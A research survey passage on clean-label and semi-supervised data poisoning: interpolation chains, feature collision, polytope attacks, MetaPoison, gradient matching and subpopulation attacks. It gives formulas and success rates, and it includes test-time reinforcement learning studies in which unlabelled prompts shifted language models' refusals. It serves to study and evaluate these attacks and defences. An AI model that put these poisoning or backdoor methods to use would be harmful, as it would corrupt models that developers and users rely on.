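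Order also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues pooled all the rotated digits and trained the model on its own guesses for the whole pool, accuracy reached only 38%. The model also receives Carlini's blends all at once and in no order, but it still labels them in sequence, probably because the confidence threshold keeps it from training on distant blends until it has learned the nearer ones.

Hard pseudo-labels, which assign each example to one class, were essential. When probabilities replaced them, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 84% to 44%, because training a model on its own exact probabilities changes it little. Hard pseudo-labels also let the attack work, so developers cannot easily remove them without losing much of the benefit.

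Benign and malicious chains of intermediate examples differ only in whether the true label stays the same along the chain. A rotated 7 is still a 7, and a student photographed in 1950 has the same gender in every copy of the picture, but the correct label changes somewhere between the bird and the frog. Huang and colleagues list stable class meanings among their method's assumptions, but the learner cannot test that assumption without labels for the intermediate data.

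### Newer models that train on their own guesses

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested interpolation chains on current models. Carlini's network had 1.4 million parameters and was trained from scratch. Developers now usually start from a large pretrained image model, which changes how much they need unlabelled data. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) adapted two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, and found that training on a few labelled pictures alone often did as well as FixMatch and similar algorithms. A developer who trains this way uses no unlabelled pictures, so an attacker has nowhere to insert a chain. However, Zhang and colleagues got better results by pooling several adapted models' guesses about unlabelled pictures and training on those, which could make the attack possible again. The chain would presumably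 have to mislead most of the models in the pool.

Later work on poisoning unlabelled images has mostly dealt with backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues added a faint repeating pattern to pictures of the desired class and relied on the model to guess that class correctly, so that it would learn to associate the pattern with the label. Poisoning 0.2% of the data made the model misclassify more than 80% of test pictures carrying the pattern in most settings. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cut the average success rate of such attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%, partly by blurring the pictures. Blurring removes fine patterns but would leave a blend of two pictures largely intact, so this result is little evidence of how well the defence would work against chains.

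Some language models now learn from their own guesses too. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why more votes do not make this safe. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ½ − γ, the majority of m votes is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of 257 votes is wrong with probability at least 99%, and the large majority makes the wrong label look reliable.

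In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models this way on mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests, 60 for every 100 problems. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to similar requests. They conclude that the training strengthens whatever behavior already dominates, but their results only partly support this. Harmful answers became rarer in 13 of 15 combinations of model and request type and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. However, another model's rate fell from 74% to zero, even though most of its answers were harmful at the start. Khattar and colleagues suggest that refusals win the vote more easily because they tend to end in the same words, while harmful answers vary.

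When Khattar and colleagues instead added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions, the effect reversed and all five models gave harmful answers more often, with the largest rise from 4% to 20%. These prompts did not form a chain between harmless and harmful requests, so the experiment shows that unlabelled text can shift what a model refuses, but not that a label can spread step by step as it did in Carlini's images.

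## How can one correctly labelled image capture an image of another class?

Carlini's blends work only as unlabelled data. When a person labels every training picture, an attacker can use feature collisions instead.

### Matching the features but not the picture

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one particular fish as a dog. The fish is the target, and an ordinary picture of a dog is the base example. Shafahi and colleagues search for the picture x that minimises

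‖h(x) − h(target)‖² + β‖x − base‖².

The feature term, on the left, is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish, and it is small when the network represents the two almost identically. The pixel term, on the right, is the squared distance between x and the dog picture, and it is small when x still looks like the same dog to a person. The attacker tunes β, the weight of the pixel term, until the result looks untouched.

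The search starts from the base example and alternates between two steps. The first changes every pixel slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's, regardless of how this affects the picture. The second averages the result with the base image to move it part of the way back. The attacker needs a copy of the network to compute h, but never alters the fish or adds it to the training data.

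A toy case with two input values and one feature shows why this can work. Let h(x) = 10x₁ + x₂, with the base at (0, 0) and the target at (0, 5), so that their feature values are 0 and 5. Changing only x₂, the attacker would have to move the base by 5 units, which would turn it into the target. Changing only x₁, half a unit is enough. The search finds almost exactly that shortcut. With β = 1 and a step size of 0.004, it goes as follows:

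| Round | x₁ | x₂ | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.040 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.047 | 4.79 |
| Final | 0.493 | 0.049 | 4.98 |

The final point is about half a unit from the base and almost 5 units from the target, so an annotator would give it the base's label. But a last layer that receives only h can hardly separate it from the target. If the layer is trained to give this point the base's label, it will probably give the target that label too.

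A real image has thousands of pixel values, so there are many more directions in which small changes add up to a large change in features.

### One image against a frozen network

An earlier attack had already used a single training picture to change the label of a test picture. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a large pretrained image network, froze everything but its last layer, and trained that layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They then asked how the model's loss on a target, a measure of how wrong it is there, would change if someone slightly altered one training picture and retrained. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate this without retraining for every possible alteration. For each pixel of the training picture z, the estimate is

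−∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z),

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights and ∇ₓ the rate of change with respect to the pixels. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Changing a pixel changes how strongly z pulls on the weights. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a movement of the weights, which is largest in directions where the other training pictures offer little resistance. The remaining factor converts the movement into a change in the loss on the target.

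Koh and Liang moved the pixels a tiny step in the most harmful direction, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times for each target. The clean model had classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly, and they attacked each of those 591 separately. Altering one training picture reversed the model's answer on 335 of them (57%), altering two reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one.

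In another test, one altered training picture reversed the model's predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. The picture showed both a dog and a fish, and the model classified it with less confidence than any other training picture. Ambiguous pictures have a high loss, which gives them more influence on the weights.

The alterations were tiny in pixels, less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class, but in feature space they were about as large as the corresponding average distance. Koh and Liang required each altered picture to match the original when both were rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Taken literally, this requirement means that saving the altered picture in such a file would undo the attack, so the experiment is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a practical threat.

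Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and the same two classes, but added a new picture instead of altering an existing one. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poison image, and the retrained model mislabelled the target every time. Its median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The success rate was still 100% when they limited the change in each pixel to two brightness levels, a change that an ordinary image file can store.

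Adding the poison image rotated the boundary by an average of 23 degrees, measured as the angle between the last layer's weights after training with and without the image. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the data. Each run started from random weights, so two clean runs could also end at slightly different angles, and the figure may overstate the effect of the poison.

### Why the poison image was so easy to fit

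The attack works only if the last layer gives the poison image its correct label, "dog", even though the image's features place it among the fish. In this experiment, the last layer was almost certain to do so, because it had 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and was trained on only 1,801 images, including the poison. Suppose the target score is +1 for each dog and −1 for each fish. Each image gives one linear equation, w·h(x) = ±1. With 2,048 unknowns and 1,801 equations, an exact solution exists for any set of labels, unless one image's features are a weighted sum of the other images' features.

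The surplus of weights also explains how such a large rotation could reduce accuracy so little. The features of 1,800 clean images span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions. In the remaining 248 or more, the weights can change without affecting the score of any clean training image. The poison image generally has some component in those dimensions, so training can change its score by changing the weights there. The target has nearly the same features, so its score changes too. Other test images also have small components there, which probably accounts for the slight loss of accuracy.

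Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. But when they added 900 pictures of cats to the training set as a third class, all 100 attacks they tried still succeeded, although the network now had 2,700 clean images to fit. By their count, it also had three times as many weights.

Later success rates are much lower. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) used 500 poison images at a time to attack a frozen network trained on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, depending on how much each pixel could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), the attack's success rate ranged from 46% to 72% in tests that varied the number of poison images and the size of the dataset.

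The number of weights probably explains part of this. The network that Han and colleagues used has 512 features and ten classes, so its last layer has about 5,000 weights for 50,000 training images and may not be able to fit every stray example. For a similar reason, Koh and Liang expected their attack to become harder with more training data. But the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation, because a different attack on the same network, described below, succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials.

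Success also depends on the target image. Xu and colleagues found that feature collision on a frozen network succeeded much less often when clean models had classified the target confidently throughout training.

### When every layer can change

End-to-end training can move the poison image instead of the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network for CIFAR-10, with an airplane as the target and a frog as the base example. Before retraining, the poison frog's features overlapped with the airplane's, as intended. After retraining, the poison frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among airplanes, and the boundary had not moved. The match had relied on flaws in the early layers, which responded to pixel patterns unrelated to airplanes. Training on a correctly labelled frog that contains those patterns corrects the flaws. Developers use nearly the same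 procedure, called adversarial training, to make networks more robust.

The attacker therefore needs a similarity that training cannot easily remove. Shafahi and colleagues put a faint copy of the target over each base example before running the search:

new base = γ · target + (1 − γ) · base.

This is the formula for Carlini's blends, but with γ at 0.3, every picture is only 30% of the way to the target. Most people would still call it a frog, whereas at 50% the airplane is plainly visible. Even at 30%, some of the frogs do not look entirely clean, though a reviewer who has not seen the target may not notice what is wrong.

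They also used many poison images, each made from a different base. With 50 of them and a 30% overlay, about 60% of attacks made the network label a bird as a dog, the only mistake they counted as a success. There were 30 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. The success rate rose with more poison images and fell with a fainter overlay. When the attacker wanted airplanes labelled as frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes the network was least sure of.

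They repeated the attack on one airplane, leaving out one ingredient each time. It failed without the overlay, without the search for matching features, and when all 50 poison images came from the same frog. Fifty versions of one frog seem to teach the network what that frog looks like, whereas 50 different frogs share only the overlay with the target. This test used a single target, so it is weak evidence that every attack needs all three.

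The network was also easy to attack. It classified only 74.5% of clean test pictures correctly, and Shafahi and colleagues started from trained weights and retrained for just ten passes at a low learning rate. Later methods such as gradient matching are designed for attacking networks trained from scratch.

### Rotating the boundary or moving the target

Even when the attack with 50 poison images worked, the boundary in the last layer turned by only a fraction of a degree, and the target moved instead. In the number-line example, the frozen network corresponds to moving the boundary from 5 to 6, which takes in a target at 5.5. In this attack, the boundary stays at 5 and the target moves from 5.5 to, say, 4.5. The overlay ties the target's features to those of the poison images, so when training moves the poison frogs towards the other frogs, the target airplane moves too.

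This fits Papyan and colleagues' finding that ordinary training gathers the examples of each class around their mean. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures that carried a trigger were mislabelled, and training similarly moved their features towards the mean of their assigned class. Because those pictures had wrong labels, the result shows that features can move this way but not how readily correctly labelled examples cause the movement.

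"Shifting the boundary" can therefore refer to two different mechanisms. Both expand the set of pictures the model labels "frog" to include an airplane, but they change the network differently. A developer who compared the last layer's weights before and after training might notice the 23-degree rotation, but would see almost no change in the end-to-end case.

### Surrounding the target

Both versions of feature collision require a copy of the victim's network, because pictures that match in one network's feature space may not match in another's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) first tried to match the target in several substitute networks at once. But each network adds hundreds or thousands of feature values to match, and the search often matched them by making the target visible in the poison image, as in a picture of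 a hook that came to contain almost an entire fish.

They found that the poison examples do not need to be close to the target if they surround it. The last layer's regions are convex, so if it labels several poison examples "ship", it also labels every point between them "ship". A point lies between them if its features are a weighted average of theirs:

h(target) = c₁h(p₁) + … + cₖh(pₖ), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

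For example, poison examples at (5, 3) and (5, −3) capture a target at (5, 0), although each is 3 units away from it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target is not such an average, some linear classifier labels all the poison examples "ship" and the target something else.

The attack based on this result is called convex polytope, after the shape whose corners are the poison examples. It searches for small pixel changes to the poison examples that bring the target inside the shape, or at least close to it, in every substitute network. The search alternates between finding the best weights c for each network and moving the pixels one small step. It also switches off random parts of the substitute networks to imitate a larger and more varied collection.

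The guarantee will almost never apply exactly on a network the attacker has not seen. Five poison images span at most four dimensions, and the feature space has hundreds, so the target will nearly always lie at least slightly outside the polytope they form. Zhu and colleagues argue that the attack still has an advantage, because there is more space near a polytope than near a single point.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 18 substitute networks of six designs. The victims were eight other networks, two of which had designs the attacker had not used. They retrained each victim's last layer on 500 pictures, including five poisoned ships meant to make it label a particular frog as a ship. Across 50 frogs, feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on any victim, while convex polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most of them.

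Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that nothing in the search pushes the target further in once it is inside the polytope, so it tends to stay near the edge. This is a weakness because features shift from one network to another, which can move the target outside. Suppose three poison examples form an equilateral triangle, each 3 units from the centre. A target at the centre stays inside if it shifts by up to 1.5 units in any direction, but a target just inside an edge can fall out after a tiny shift.

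Their bullseye attack fixes every weight at 1/k, so the search brings the average of the k poison examples to the target. Fixing the weights helped against frozen networks, where a version of bullseye succeeded 7.4 percentage points more often than convex polytope, averaged over the course of the search. Zhu and colleagues had considered convex polytope's variable weights an advantage because they gave the search more freedom.

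Bullseye polytope was also much faster than convex polytope, because it does not have to find the weights. A full search took 47 minutes with the basic form of bullseye, compared with 1,002 for convex polytope. On newer hardware, Xu and colleagues report 40 seconds for a feature collision, 100 seconds for bullseye and more than an hour for convex polytope.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether centring the target made the difference by trying nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. In general, the attack succeeded more often when the weights were closer to equal, especially on network designs the attacker had not used.

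Surrounding the target helps even when the attacker knows the network. In the experiments by Han and colleagues where feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, bullseye succeeded in 95% to 100%. This is probably because a tight limit on pixel changes can keep each poison image from reaching the target, but their average can still reach it if they miss in different directions.

### How many poison images, and how much knowledge

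More poison images made the attack on unseen networks more successful:

| Poison images in a training set of 500 | Bullseye | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | – |
| 5 | 43% | 37% |
| 7 | 50% | – |
| 10 | 58% | 51% |
| 25 | 75% | – |

*Success rates from Aghakhani and colleagues, averaged over eight networks with frozen features, after a shortened search.*

When Aghakhani and colleagues examined the failed attacks, they usually found genuine frogs very close to the target in the victim model's feature space. The model then labelled the target as a frog, and often some of the poisoned ships too. Adding more poison images helped because they outnumbered the nearby frogs, not because they surrounded the target any better. Allowing larger pixel changes helped only up to a point. Raising the limit tenfold from the smallest value tested increased the success rate from 4.5% to 42.5%, but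 tripling the limit again left the rate at about 43%.

The number of poison images needed seems to depend less on the size of the target's class than on how many images lie close to the target. In this respect, the networks behaved more like the nearest-neighbour rule than the nearest-mean rule. Poison images therefore also tend to lie among images with a different label, which is what nearest-neighbour filters check for.

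Frogs and ships were a slightly easier pair than average. A version of bullseye succeeded 41% of the time across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets each, compared with 47% for frogs labelled as ships.

These attacks are also harder to carry out against end-to-end training. When Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target only in the last layer's feature space, almost no attacks succeeded. Surrounding it in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on designs the attacker had used as substitutes. Bullseye, also applied to several layers, beat convex polytope by an average of 18 to 27 percentage points with a shorter search. Both did poorly on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the substitutes.

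These results also depend on what the attacker knows. In the experiments above, the attacker trained the substitute networks on the same 48,000 pictures as the victim's network. When the two sets of pictures did not overlap, the success rates of both polytope attacks against frozen networks fell to between 20% and 25%, and bullseye lost nearly all its advantage.

The number of substitute networks matters even more. Aghakhani and colleagues also report an outside benchmark that gave the attacker only one network and a tighter limit on pixel changes. Bullseye succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used that network, 10% when the victim used the same design with different weights, and between 6% and 9% for other designs. The attack works on unknown networks only if the attacker can imitate them with a varied set of substitutes trained on similar data.

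### From one picture to one object

So far, the attacker has needed the exact picture that the model will later see. In practice, someone who wants a camera to misidentify a car cannot know the angle in advance. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's features with the average features of several photographs of the same car. They still used only five poison images, this time of frogs. With five photographs spaced evenly around the car, the frozen networks labelled 49.6% of its other views as a frog, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph.

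*DRL-CLBA* (2026) extends feature collision to a backdoor in speech recognition. It matches the features of correctly labelled recordings to those of recordings that contain a trigger, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen label. The attacker can then add the trigger to recordings made after the model was trained.

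## Do these attacks survive full training and realistic tests?

If the victim trains a network from scratch, the feature function h that a collision relies on does not exist yet when the attacker crafts the poison images. The weights start at random values, the images arrive in random order, and most developers also crop and flip the images at random (data augmentation), so two networks trained on the same data end up with different features. The poison images also help shape those features, which is how Shafahi and colleagues' poison frog ended up back among the other frogs in feature space. When Huang and colleagues added feature collisions to the training data of networks trained from scratch, none of the attacks succeeded at any poison budget.

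### Choosing images by their effect on training

An attacker can avoid relying on h by stating the goal directly. Write L(x, y; θ) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with label y. The attacker looks for the set of poison images P that minimises

L(target, desired label; θ\*(P)),

where θ\*(P) stands for the weights that minimise the ordinary training loss on the clean images and P together.

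This is a bilevel problem, because checking any choice of P means solving a second problem, which is training the model. In the number-line example, a simple formula gives the result of training, so the attacker can calculate how many points to add. There is no such formula for a neural network. Training in Huang and colleagues' setting takes about 100,000 steps, and changing one pixel can affect all of them.

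In MetaPoison, the attacker simulates only two training steps ahead, using 24 substitute networks that are each at a different stage of training. In every round, each network takes two training steps on data that includes the poison images, and the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would have altered the loss on the target. The attacker averages these results across the networks, adjusts the pixels, and trains each network a little further. Networks that finish training restart from new random weights. The attacker repeats this process for 60 rounds to produce the final poison images.

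In one test, the substitute networks still classified the target correctly, on average, two training steps after seeing the finished poison images. Each step moved the target only slightly towards the wrong label, but these small effects added up over the victim's training. The images had to be crafted on several substitute networks, because images crafted on only one did not work on new networks.

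When 1% of CIFAR-10's training images (500 images) were poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network's design and the pair of classes. The success rate fell most between 1% and 0.1%, although even a single altered dog image occasionally worked. The target's features drifted towards the poison class during training, much as in the end-to-end attack with overlays, even though the poison images did not lie near the target in feature space.

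### Imitating the target's gradient

MetaPoison needs computation equivalent to almost 9,000 passes through the training data, according to *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), which replaces the simulated training steps with a simpler condition.

A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and training moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker who could add the target with the wrong label would produce a gradient gₜ that pulls the network towards that label. Clean-label poisoning rules this out, but the attacker can alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient gₚ points in a similar direction. The method, called gradient matching, minimises

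B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖),

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

Even a poor match can lower the target's loss for the wrong label. A small training step of size α along −gₚ changes that loss by about −α(gₜ · gₚ). Suppose a network has two weights, with gₜ = (0, 2) and gₚ = (3, 1). The gradients are 72 degrees apart and B is 0.68, yet a step of size 0.1 still lowers the loss by about 0.2. In practice the clean images also contribute to each step and usually raise that loss, so the poison images have to outweigh them.

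Geiping and colleagues prove that if the whole training gradient stays aligned with gₜ and the steps are small enough, the target's loss for the wrong label keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. However, a vanishing gradient does not guarantee that the network mislabels the target. The attacker also matches gradients only at the weights of a single trained network, and the proof does not show that the alignment lasts throughout training. The experiments give some evidence that it does, since the average alignment stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned network but turned negative in a clean one.

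To craft the images, the attacker holds the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels over 250 steps, using random cropping and flipping as augmentation. The attack succeeded 33% of the time when only the victim used augmentation, but 91% of the time when the attacker used it too.

| Method | Small 6-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye | 79% | 4% |
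| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

*Success rates from Geiping and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and training from scratch, for 10 targets and 8 victim networks each. Pixels could change by up to 32 brightness levels on the small network (16 for MetaPoison) and 16 on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network.*

The older methods failed on the deeper network but not on the small one, so training from scratch does not always defeat them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, whose developers had tuned it for smaller pixel changes combined with slight shifts in color.

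### What 0.05% of ImageNet means

Gradient matching also required little enough computation to try on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Crafting the poison images took less than four hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. With 0.05% of the training images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 8 levels, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues generally used ten targets on ImageNet, with one victim network for each, so 80% would be eight successes.

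The budget is larger than it sounds because all the poison images come from one class, the one whose label the target should receive. Each ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the dataset, so the attacker altered roughly half of the class. On CIFAR-10, a 1% budget is a tenth of a class.

One source could plausibly control a tenth of a class, but controlling half would require many sources or an insider. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images, for "frog", and 14, for "dog". Huang and colleagues suggest spreading the poison over several classes instead. With poison equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 in each of its ten classes, they got a target bird labelled as the attacker wanted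 40% to 50% of the time, but this took ten times the usual number of poisoned images.

Poisoning can still work after some of the poison images are removed. Geiping and colleagues randomly discarded half of the victim's data, poison included, in five ImageNet runs, and the attack succeeded every time. When they discarded 70%, it succeeded in three of five runs.

### Which results held up under common conditions

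Early papers tested their attacks on different networks, with different limits on pixel changes, and often on just one pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, with random targets and 100 trials each, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks were backdoors. The clean-label backdoor puts a small patch on images that are hard to classify, and the hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collisions with patched images.

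| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Usual optimiser and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4% | – | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network design unknown to attacker | 4% | 16% | – | 2% |
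| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

*Success rates from Schwarzschild and colleagues. A dash means that the original setting already met the condition or that they did not run the test. For convex polytope with the usual optimiser, their main text gives 19% and their appendix 12%.*

Feature collision depended heavily on its original setup. The victim was the same weak network that Shafahi and colleagues had attacked, retrained on its original dataset. The attack also had no strict limit on pixel changes, and one poisoned cat image was unrecognisable, so "clean-label" is a doubtful description. The convex polytope attack was more robust, and its success rate rose when the features came from a different dataset, as is normal in transfer learning.

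Poison budgets were also hard to compare, because a success rate means little without both the share and the number of poison images. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poison at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

They then set up a benchmark that limits pixel changes to 8 levels. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images, feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye had average success rates between 0.7% and 2.3% across three network designs, and gradient matching averaged 26%. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the design the attacker had used to craft the images, but only 8% of the time on VGG11, an older design. Geiping and colleagues raised the VGG11 rate to 35% by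 crafting the images on a mixture of all three designs.

Gradient matching survives full training, but the 90% success rate in its paper is close to a best case. When the permitted pixel changes were halved and training was longer, the rate on the same network design fell by half. Gradient matching is also not clearly the strongest method in every test. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, bullseye succeeded in 11 of 25 trials with training from scratch and gradient matching in 8, a difference too small to rank them.

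Two groups tested their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 data with 0.5% poison and succeeded more than 15% of the time. Geiping and colleagues tried one ImageNet target and succeeded in only one of five runs, even with pixel changes of up to 32 levels.

### One picture or one object?

Most of these attacks change the label of one picture and little else. Flipping the target defeated most feature collisions, as the table shows. Gradient matching leaves overall accuracy within about 0.1 percentage points of normal. When Geiping and colleagues used the same 1% budget for several unrelated targets from one class, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. If the attack had moved the boundary of the whole class, adding targets should have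 lowered the success rate much less.

Aghakhani and colleagues had already made an attack work on unseen views of a car, but with frozen networks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested networks trained from scratch. They first used gradient matching to craft poison images from one view of a car, then tested the attack on other views. It worked mainly on views close to the original.

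Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a small set of views and changed the objective. A correctly labelled image tends to have a small gradient because the network already fits it, whereas the target with a wrong label has a large one. Gradient matching compares only directions, so the poison images' gradients may point the right way but be too small. They therefore multiplied B by the squared distance between the two gradients, so that the objective also favours gradients of similar size.

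Direction alone, with 1% poison and training from scratch, made four network designs give the car the desired label in 64% of views on average. That figure includes the views the attacker had used. The combined objective raised it to 83%. For pictures of different birds of the same species, direction alone averaged 40% and the combined objective averaged 62%. The attack can therefore spread from a few examples to a natural group, though it works less well when the group's members vary more. In a test that varied background and lighting, the combined objective succeeded 55% of the time.

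These targets may have been unusually easy. Chen and colleagues took the cars from a different dataset than the training images and shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels. Feature collision succeeded on 28% of the car views against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 1% in Geiping and colleagues' test with the same budget and pixel limit. Chen and colleagues also retrained the attacker's network several times while crafting the images, which could explain part of the gap.

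The attacker must also guess how the victim trains. When the attacker prepared for augmentation that the victim did not use, success with the combined objective dropped from 90% to 34%.

### Easy and hard targets

Huang and colleagues noticed that success depended more on the particular target than on the pair of classes. Xu and colleagues measured this dependence on the target by using gradient matching on 100 pictures of airplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels on every picture in eight training runs. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the picture-label combinations succeeded in every run and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

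To predict which targets are hard without running an attack, they trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes each and recorded how often the networks classified a picture correctly:

EPA = (number of correct answers) / (number of networks × number of passes).

A picture has an ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) near 1 when nearly every network got it right from early in training. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

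The low-EPA targets include pictures that clean networks already misclassify, such as a car with an EPA of 0.03, so part of the gap comes from ordinary errors. But a gap remained in transfer learning, where Xu and colleagues kept only targets that all the clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye succeeded on 50% of the high-EPA targets and 95% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1% and 28%.

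Adding more poisoned data did little to close the gap between hard and easy targets. In one test, raising the poison from 1% to 5% of the data raised the success rate on the ten hardest targets only from 64% to 73%. The ten easiest targets reached 70% when just 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

EPA is less useful for ordinary targets than for these extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for bullseye but only −0.14 for gradient matching, where it accounts for about 2% of the variation in success. Gradient matching succeeds every time on so many targets that a simple correlation may understate the link. Still, Xu and colleagues call EPA "reliable", which seems too strong given how weak it is on a random sample. On TinyImageNet the prediction sometimes reversed. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the targets predicted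 to be hardest and 25% of those predicted to be easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to learn stable predictions.

Three other measures address some of EPA's limits:

- The dominant prediction score counts how often the networks gave a picture their most common label, so it does not require the true label. It predicted success slightly less well than EPA.
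- The poisoning distance is the length of the shortest single step along −gₜ that makes a clean network give the target the desired label. Unlike EPA, it can differ between wrong labels for the same picture, and it needs only a trained network.
- The last measure takes the weights after that step and estimates the smallest poison budget that could make training settle there, using a theorem first proved for simple linear models.

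For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label with the hardest. The poisoning distance and the budget estimate each ranked the two correctly in eight classes, but the average differences were small compared with the variation between images.

A developer cannot find vulnerable inputs just by looking for those the finished model is unsure about. In one comparison, two groups of airplanes both had final confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded on 47% of the group with higher EPA and 91% of the group with lower EPA.

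### Large pretrained models

Nobody appears to have published a test of gradient matching on a large pretrained vision model, and Xu and colleagues list such models as future work. Recent research on poisoning CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, mostly gives the attacker more freedom. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) considers attacks in which the attacker supplies captions that name the wrong class. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) aims to make such captions plausible enough to pass as ordinary web text, including in attacks on one specific image.

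An attacker who posts images for CLIP's original training data can usually write the captions too, so they have little need for hidden pixel changes. Clean-label attacks matter more when a developer downloads a public model, freezes it and trains a new last layer on images that someone has checked. The attacker can download the same model. Bullseye succeeded 85% of the time against a known network in a similar setting, though that network was much smaller. It used 25 poison images out of 2,500.

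## How many examples does it take to redefine a whole concept?

Gradient matching could make a model mislabel a car from angles the attacker had never seen, but the target was still one car, and a group such as all pictures of spaniels varies much more. Most studies of groups and concepts let the attacker attach wrong labels, so the number of examples they use is hard to compare with the number used in feature collisions. The main exception is Nightshade, an attack on image generators.

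### Attacking a natural group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to lower a model's accuracy on one subpopulation while leaving its accuracy on the rest nearly unchanged. They measured the drop on members of the subpopulation whom the attacker had never seen. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or training data, but has similar data and, in most tests, knows the network's design.

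The attacker first has to pick a group. If the data has annotations, such as age and race for photographs of faces, those can define the group. Otherwise the attacker trains a network on the similar data, records the activations of a late layer, compresses them to a few numbers per example, and sorts the examples into 100 clusters. A cluster need not match any category that people use, although one in the face data consisted mainly of older white men.

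The attacker takes members of the group from the similar data and gives them all the same wrong label. The number of these poisoned examples is α times the number of group members in the training set, so at α = 1 the group has as many wrong labels as right ones.

| Data and model | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large pretrained network | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
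| Gender from faces, large pretrained network | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
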